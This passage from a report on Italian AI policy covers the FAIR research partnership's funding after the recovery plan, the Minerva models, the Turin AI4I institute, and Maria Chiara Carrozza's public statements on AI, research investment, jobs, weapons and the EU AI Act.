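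Minerva is small by international standards, and its main value to Italy is probably the experience of building it. The group has since released ChatMinerva with Babelscape, a Sapienza spin-off. ChatMinerva reads images and documents, searches the web and handles texts of up to 32,000 tokens. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *ChatMinerva, the Italian AI with real-time web access, arrives*, Navigli said that the team built it with "more passion than budget". The article does not mention FAIR, but ChatMinerva grew out of Minerva 7B, and the team improved the new system using conversations from the earlier model's public trial.

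### After the recovery money

*FAIR*, from MOX, a mathematics laboratory at the Politecnico di Milano, gives the project's dates as January 2023 to December 2025. The PNRR's overall deadlines expired in August 2026.

The partners meant the foundation to outlast the grant. Politecnico di Milano's *Fondazione FAIR* describes the foundation's purpose as carrying out AI projects under the PNRR "and any subsequent funding". In their proposal, the partners planned to appoint an innovation manager, draw up a business plan and sell services to keep the hub going. The foundation still existed at the end of 2025, and the programme in Fondazione FAIR's *FAIR General Conference 2025* (2025) lists De Pietro and Conti in their original posts. FBK wrote after the conference that the foundation "continues its role" as a national infrastructure, but named no new source of money. It is unclear whether the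 government followed the 2024–2026 Strategy's advice to invest more in FAIR, or whether the foundation found other funding.

FAIR's partners were still waiting for some of their PNRR money in 2026. FBK (2026) reported in March that it had received 17 million of about 40 million euros across all its PNRR projects, and expected the ministry to pay the rest in September and October. It had completed all its cascade calls, expected no cuts and was still adding people to its projects.

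Fixed-term researchers elsewhere had worse prospects. The trade union CGIL estimated that 9,000 fixed-term university research contracts and 23,500 research fellowships had expired or would expire in 2025 and 2026, just over 2,600 of them funded by the PNRR, according to Il Post's *Perché migliaia di ricercatori universitari perderanno il lavoro* (2025). The government was willing to renew only a small share. These figures cover all disciplines, and the number of FAIR researchers among them is unknown.

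The Madia law let public research bodies such as the CNR give permanent posts to temporary staff until the end of 2026, but it never applied to universities, according to a Quotidiano.net article excerpted in Zazoom's *Finito il Pnrr la ricerca italiana torna precaria* (2026). Universities led eight of FAIR's ten spokes, so many FAIR recruits probably never had this route to a permanent job.

### A network or a single institute

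While FAIR was spreading money among existing groups, the government was also building a single AI centre in Turin, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence for Industry (AI4I). FAIR does basic research and AI4I works on industrial applications, but they also represent different ideas of how a country with limited funds should organise AI research.

FAIR's partners argued, as the ministries had in policy B.1, that Italy's scattered groups needed to join forces in a network. They also wanted money and jobs to reach the south as well as the north. De Pietro said in Florence that, with the large technology companies dominating the field, working with researchers and public administrations was "the only way for our companies to be competitive".

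AI4I's supporters put more weight on lasting funding and the needs of industry. When it advertised for a founding director in 2024, the institute promised "long-term national funding" and said it aimed to become the leading national AI centre (Consulate General of Italy in Boston, *Institute of Artificial Intelligence for Industry AI4I*, 2024). Its president, the economist Fabio Pammolli, said in an interview reported by AI4I (2025) that Italy's smaller manufacturers have deep expertise and a great deal of data but "have always struggled to extract full value from the knowledge they already possess". Emanuele Orsini, president of the employers' federation Confindustria, has since said that his members are very interested in the institute's "operational solutions", according to AI4I.

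FAIR started faster than the Turin centre, going from call to launch in less than a year, because its researchers and laboratories already existed. In October 2023 the business minister, Adolfo Urso, said that the Turin centre would be operational immediately, with 20 million euros a year, although it did not yet have a site (ANSA, 2023). Three ministers presented the institute in May 2024, but it was still looking for a director that September and did not find its headquarters until December.

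AI4I has since caught up somewhat. It announced that its supercomputer, Peano, entered the TOP500 list of the world's most powerful machines in 2026, and it says that by October it had a robotics laboratory and a service with 160 technology providers. It is too early to know whether these facilities and contacts have made Italian manufacturers more productive.

Minerva is some evidence for both sides. It came out of the network, but a single university team built it on one large shared computer. Paolo Traverso, who leads FAIR's Spoke 2, himself complained about a weakness of scattered funding at the 2025 conference, saying that "Italy is full of pilot projects" and that organisations are reluctant to go beyond experiments. He thought the Trento work showed how to do better.

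The biggest practical difference may be how long the funding lasts. FAIR's grant averaged 38 million euros a year, nearly twice AI4I's budget, but it covered three years, while AI4I is allocated 20 million euros every year. A government could also fund a network annually, though not from the PNRR.

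## What Carrozza has said about AI capacity and governance

Carrozza spoke about AI in newspaper interviews and lectures throughout her presidency, usually alongside robotics, health or the environment. She was fairly specific about what Italian research needed, above all steady investment and larger alliances, but mostly kept to general principles on how governments should regulate AI.

### Investment and the size of Italian firms

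In May 2021, a month after taking office, Carrozza gave two interviews about technology. When asked in Andrei's *Più sviluppo e lavoro con l'hi-tech* (2021) whether a public body like the CNR might fall behind now that private companies led the field, she said she thought it would not if Italy invested enough. She said that vaccines and other new products would not exist without basic research from years before, so the country had to fund every stage from basic research to finished technology. She called the recovery plan a historic opportunity, but said that the CNR would have to run its projects with less bureaucracy to have a role in it. She also thought that too much regulation had set back Italian research spin-offs, which had once done well.

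Carrozza also discussed industry in Il Foglio's *La scienza di domani è buona già oggi* (2021). Italy's economy consists mostly of small and medium-sized firms, and even its large technology companies would count as medium-sized or small in China or the United States. She thought this was a reason to pay more attention to automation, where Italian knowledge and skills were strong. She wanted firms to form alliances and the country to invest in its researchers. She also criticised a tendency to keep large companies and investment funds out of new ventures, which she said stunted the ventures' growth.

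Six months later, the ministries' 2021 Programme also described fragmentation as a problem, but mainly among research groups, whereas Carrozza had been talking about companies. FAIR, the ministries' remedy, could bring laboratories together but could not make Italian firms larger, so it addressed only part of the problem she had described.

### An Italian path to technology

Carrozza made her clearest statement on national capacity on 28 October 2022, seventeen days after MUR awarded FAIR its grant. In *Siamo in piena rivoluzione tecnologica. Bisogna superare l'analfabetismo digitale*, an interview with Schenone shortly before she spoke at the science festival in Genoa, she said that over the next three years Italy had to lay the foundations for "an Italian path to technological development", with permanent research infrastructures.

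She did not explain what would make this path Italian. Her examples came mostly from her own field: exoskeletons, robotic limbs, robots for treating autism and robots to help older people at home. She wanted Italy to compete with other advanced countries, but she did not mention dependence on foreign AI systems, which the 2024–2026 Strategy later raised as a concern. ChatGPT came out a month after the interview, which may explain the difference. Her three years also matched the recovery plan's timetable, so she was hoping to use temporary funding to build permanent facilities.

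When Schenone asked about the new AI partnership, Carrozza said that it would develop "the Italian strategy for the Internet of the future" through AI and quantum computing. She said its challenge was to bring quantum computers into scientific research and to lay the foundations for AI. This does not match FAIR's plan, which has no spoke or transversal project devoted to quantum computing. MUR funded quantum computing separately. Carrozza may have conflated the two, or the newspaper may have shortened her answer. If the description was hers, she probably did not follow FAIR's scientific plan closely.

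A year later, on 27 November 2023, she described FAIR accurately in a lecture at the University of Udine on the prospects for Italian research and innovation. Her slides, *Ricerca e innovazione* (Carrozza, 2023), list the ten spokes correctly, and the only quantum item is "Quantum AI", one of many research topics in the national doctorate. According to the slides, FAIR had recruited 128 people in its first year, about half the number planned at the launch. Women made up 24 per cent of its researchers. The target was 40 per cent, higher than the 33 per cent announced in March.

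Only about a quarter of the 42 slides concern AI, and nearly all of those describe FAIR and the doctorate. Carrozza gave more space to robotics, including the medical robotics initiative Fit4MedRob and an underwater vehicle that CNR researchers had used to survey the Ross Sea in Antarctica. The slides also give some support to her 2021 claim that Italy was strong in automation. Italian companies installed 11,475 industrial robots in 2022, 8 per cent more than the year before and 16 per cent of the EU total, second only to Germany. But a country can buy many robots without being good at developing AI.

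### Education

In the Genoa interview, Carrozza named digital illiteracy as the main obstacle to Italy's digital transition. She thought schools had to solve this by giving pupils the means to use digital technology. She had already said in 2021 that Italy had too few science and engineering graduates, especially women. In Genoa she added that women held more than half of Italian doctorates but were still under-represented in technical subjects and top posts, and earned less than men at the same level.

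She had explained her ideas about schools at greater length in Cipriani, Nocenzi and Sannella's *Intervista sulla robotica a Maria Chiara Carrozza* (2023). The title page lists her as president of the CNR, but the three sociologists interviewed her on 14 September 2020, seven months before her appointment. She wanted much closer contact between schools and universities, and she thought robots could help teach mathematics, design and biology from primary school onwards. She thought they could also introduce pupils who preferred the humanities to technical subjects, and help children with dyslexia. But she insisted that schools should measure whether the robots worked, including whether children enjoyed using them.

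### Jobs and the fear of technology

Carrozza has consistently argued that people worry too much about technology, although her reasons have changed. In 2020 she told Cipriani and colleagues that she took a pragmatic view of robots and work. She said engineers had invented robots to take over heavy, unpleasant and wearing tasks. In her view, it was not technically possible for robots to replace human labour completely, and robots and AI were no threat for the time being because they performed worse than people.

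In both of her May 2021 interviews, she said that people took a "neo-Luddite" point of view, fearing for their jobs and overlooking the opportunities. (The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.) The wording is almost identical in the two newspapers, so this was probably a prepared answer. She also told Il Foglio that AI and digital technology were already bringing people closer together, especially those who were frail or lived alone.

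By the end of 2023 she was more cautious. In an interview with the Catholic newspaper Avvenire, published on 15 December (Lavazza, 2023), she said that programs like ChatGPT were the first tools able to automate thinking, the activity most characteristic of human beings. She expected people to need retraining and new kinds of support. Her reassurance in 2020 had depended on machines being worse than people at most work, so it was bound to weaken as they improved. But she also said that AI should be explored and understood more than feared, and pointed out that scientists had used it for years in medicine, environmental research and security.

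### Scientific humanism and the Pope's message

Pope Francis's message on AI for the World Day of Peace, 1 January 2024, prompted the Avvenire interview. The Vatican (2023) released the message on 14 December 2023, the day before the interview appeared. In *Intelligenza artificiale e pace* (Francesco, 2023), the Pope welcomed scientific progress but did not assume that AI would benefit humanity. He wrote that designers' good intentions were not enough. He wanted public bodies to examine ethical problems and protect the people affected. He also wanted legal liability for those who make and use AI systems, and a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI.

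Carrozza praised the message, but she saw the "sense of limit" it described more as a frontier for research than as something to accept. Francis had written that people who try to control everything through technology risk losing control of themselves, and should accept that they are limited creatures. Carrozza called this a lucid reminder of our humanity. She then described the limits of human knowledge as something that science, by its nature, reaches towards in a continuous effort to solve open problems.

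They also had different reasons for fearing inequality. Francis thought that knowledge and wealth could accumulate in the hands of a few, and that AI could enrich a minority while impoverishing many workers. Carrozza was more concerned that people and countries left without the technology would miss opportunities where they needed them most. She proposed sharing knowledge and resources across borders, although she accepted that much depended on governments and international institutions. Both dangers can exist at once, but they call for different policies. Wider access to AI would help with the exclusion Carrozza described, but would do little about the concentration of power if everyone used systems owned by the same few companies. Lavazza asked her whether generative AI might make people think alike, to the benefit of whoever controls it. She agreed that, in an extreme case, people could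 lose their capacity for critical thought, but she did not answer the part about control.

She was firmer on human dignity. Lavazza asked whether algorithms could override human prerogatives, and she said no, so long as people stayed at the centre of progress. She called this "scientific humanism", with scientific evidence as the method and service to humanity as the aim. She said technology could improve the life of a disabled person or of someone in an exhausting job, but ready-made algorithms must not prevail over people in any context. She had used nearly the same formula with Andrei in 2021, when she called for "a new humanism" based on evidence and directed at people's well-being, so the idea was not a response to ChatGPT or to the Pope.

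Scientific humanism leaves many policy questions unanswered. Carrozza did not say which decisions should stay with people or who would enforce the rule. Francis, by contrast, gave examples of decisions that AI might come to make, such as who gets a mortgage, a job or asylum, and he wanted named parties to be accountable for the results.

Her 2020 interview had come closer to a practical proposal. When the sociologists asked about bias in robots, she said that engineers could not deal with it alone. She said neuropsychologists should evaluate a robot meant to treat autism, and sociologists should help to design robots for stations and schools so that the robots did not pass on prejudices. She thought engineers had so far worked only with ethicists, and she wanted a separate, secular test of public interest to determine whether a device harmed society or the individual citizen. She regretted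 that Italians often suspected sociologists of having a political agenda, while Americans accepted them as experts on such questions.

In that interview, she was also sceptical about how ministries consult people on research policy. She said that each discipline lobbied for itself and creativity was lost. She advised the sociologists to reach decision-makers another way, perhaps through a book, a lecture or even a play.

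### Autonomous weapons

Carrozza encountered the issue of autonomous weapons as a member of parliament, during a debate on weapons that find their own targets. In 2020 she told Cipriani and colleagues that she remained firmly opposed to them, had always refused to work on weapons and could think of nothing more terrifying. But she had also learned in parliament that the issue was more complicated than it looked from outside, because it involved all kinds of geopolitical and industrial interests. She advised finding out why researchers chose such work before judging them. She also gave brain implants as an example of a technology open to abuse, since they can treat a disability but could also alter a person's emotions or sense of pain.

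Three years later, as president of the CNR, she told Lavazza that AI-equipped weapons had strongly negative ethical implications. She compared them with the atomic bombs dropped on Japan in 1945, but thought that scientists were now more aware of the consequences of their work. She mentioned international discussions about a possible moratorium, but did not say that she supported one or that Italy should. She said scientists should encourage international cooperation, which she called "scientific solidarity".

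Francis was more definite than Carrozza about what governments should do. He argued that because a machine can never be morally responsible, people must supervise weapons in an "adequate, meaningful and consistent" way. He did not ask for a moratorium in the message either. Carrozza shared his moral objection, but in 2023 she did not publicly commit to any particular rule.

### Foundation models and the AI Act

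The most urgent question in Italian AI policy in autumn 2023 concerned foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build chatbots and other products. The European Union was in final negotiations on the AI Act, a regulation that sets duties according to risk. In November, France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, initially without sanctions.

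Many Italian researchers wanted binding rules instead. On 26 November more than 250 people signed the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi* (Giannotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023). They acknowledged that generative models had surprising abilities, but warned that the models had undisclosed training data, made unpredictable errors and could easily be used for disinformation. They also thought the longer-term effects, including "existential risks for democracy, science and work", were difficult to assess.

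Their main argument was economic. Most foundation models came from large companies outside Europe, while many Italian firms built products on top of them. If the Act left the models unregulated, those smaller firms would have to guarantee the safety of systems they could not inspect or change. Regulating the original developers would shift some of that responsibility to the companies able to carry it. The signatories said experience had shown voluntary codes to be insufficient, and they politely asked the Italian government to "continue" working for clear rules and to support "lean but certain" regulation.

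The letter had strong support in the institutions around Carrozza. The FAIR foundation and the coordinating committee of the national doctorate signed it, as did the heads or acting heads of at least four CNR institutes, including Marco Conti. Roberto Navigli, who led the work on Minerva, also signed, and so did Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers outside Italy.

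Carrozza seems not to have signed the letter. Her slides for the Udine lecture, which she gave the next day, describe FAIR at length but do not mention the AI Act. This is weak evidence that she disagreed, because the president of a public research body has good reason not to join a public appeal to the government that appoints her. Her seat on Alessio Butti's strategy committee may have made signing harder but did not rule it out, since Rita Cucchiara, another member, signed. So did the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence, whose president, Gianluigi Greco, coordinated the committee.

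Her one comment on the Act in the Avvenire interview was favourable and very general. She said that the debate since April 2021 was moving towards a "human-centric" approach that protected people's values and fundamental rights. She also mentioned FAIR as a project that took ethical and legal questions seriously, but she did not mention the letter its foundation had signed. By then the dispute was largely over, since EU negotiators had reached a provisional agreement on 9 December that included binding duties for general-purpose models. Her remark is compatible with both that agreement and the codes of conduct her government had preferred.

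### Experimental science in the age of AI

Since leaving the CNR, Carrozza has turned to the effect of AI on research itself. She lectured on this in Bergamo on 25 September 2026, at a ceremony for 55 new doctoral graduates, as reported in L'Eco di Bergamo's *Università di Bergamo, festa per 55 nuovi dottori di ricerca* (2026). The local news site Bergamonews published the lecture with an introduction, which Zazoom reposted. According to that introduction, AI is changing the methods and skills that scientists need and the relationship between theory and experiment. Experimental science therefore becomes more important, because researchers still have to form hypotheses, test them against the physical world and check the results critically.

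The argument fits her earlier insistence on measuring whether a robot helps the person who uses it. It also supports her 2022 request for permanent research infrastructures. If AI produces more hypotheses than laboratories can test, a country will need more instruments and experimental scientists as well as more computing power.
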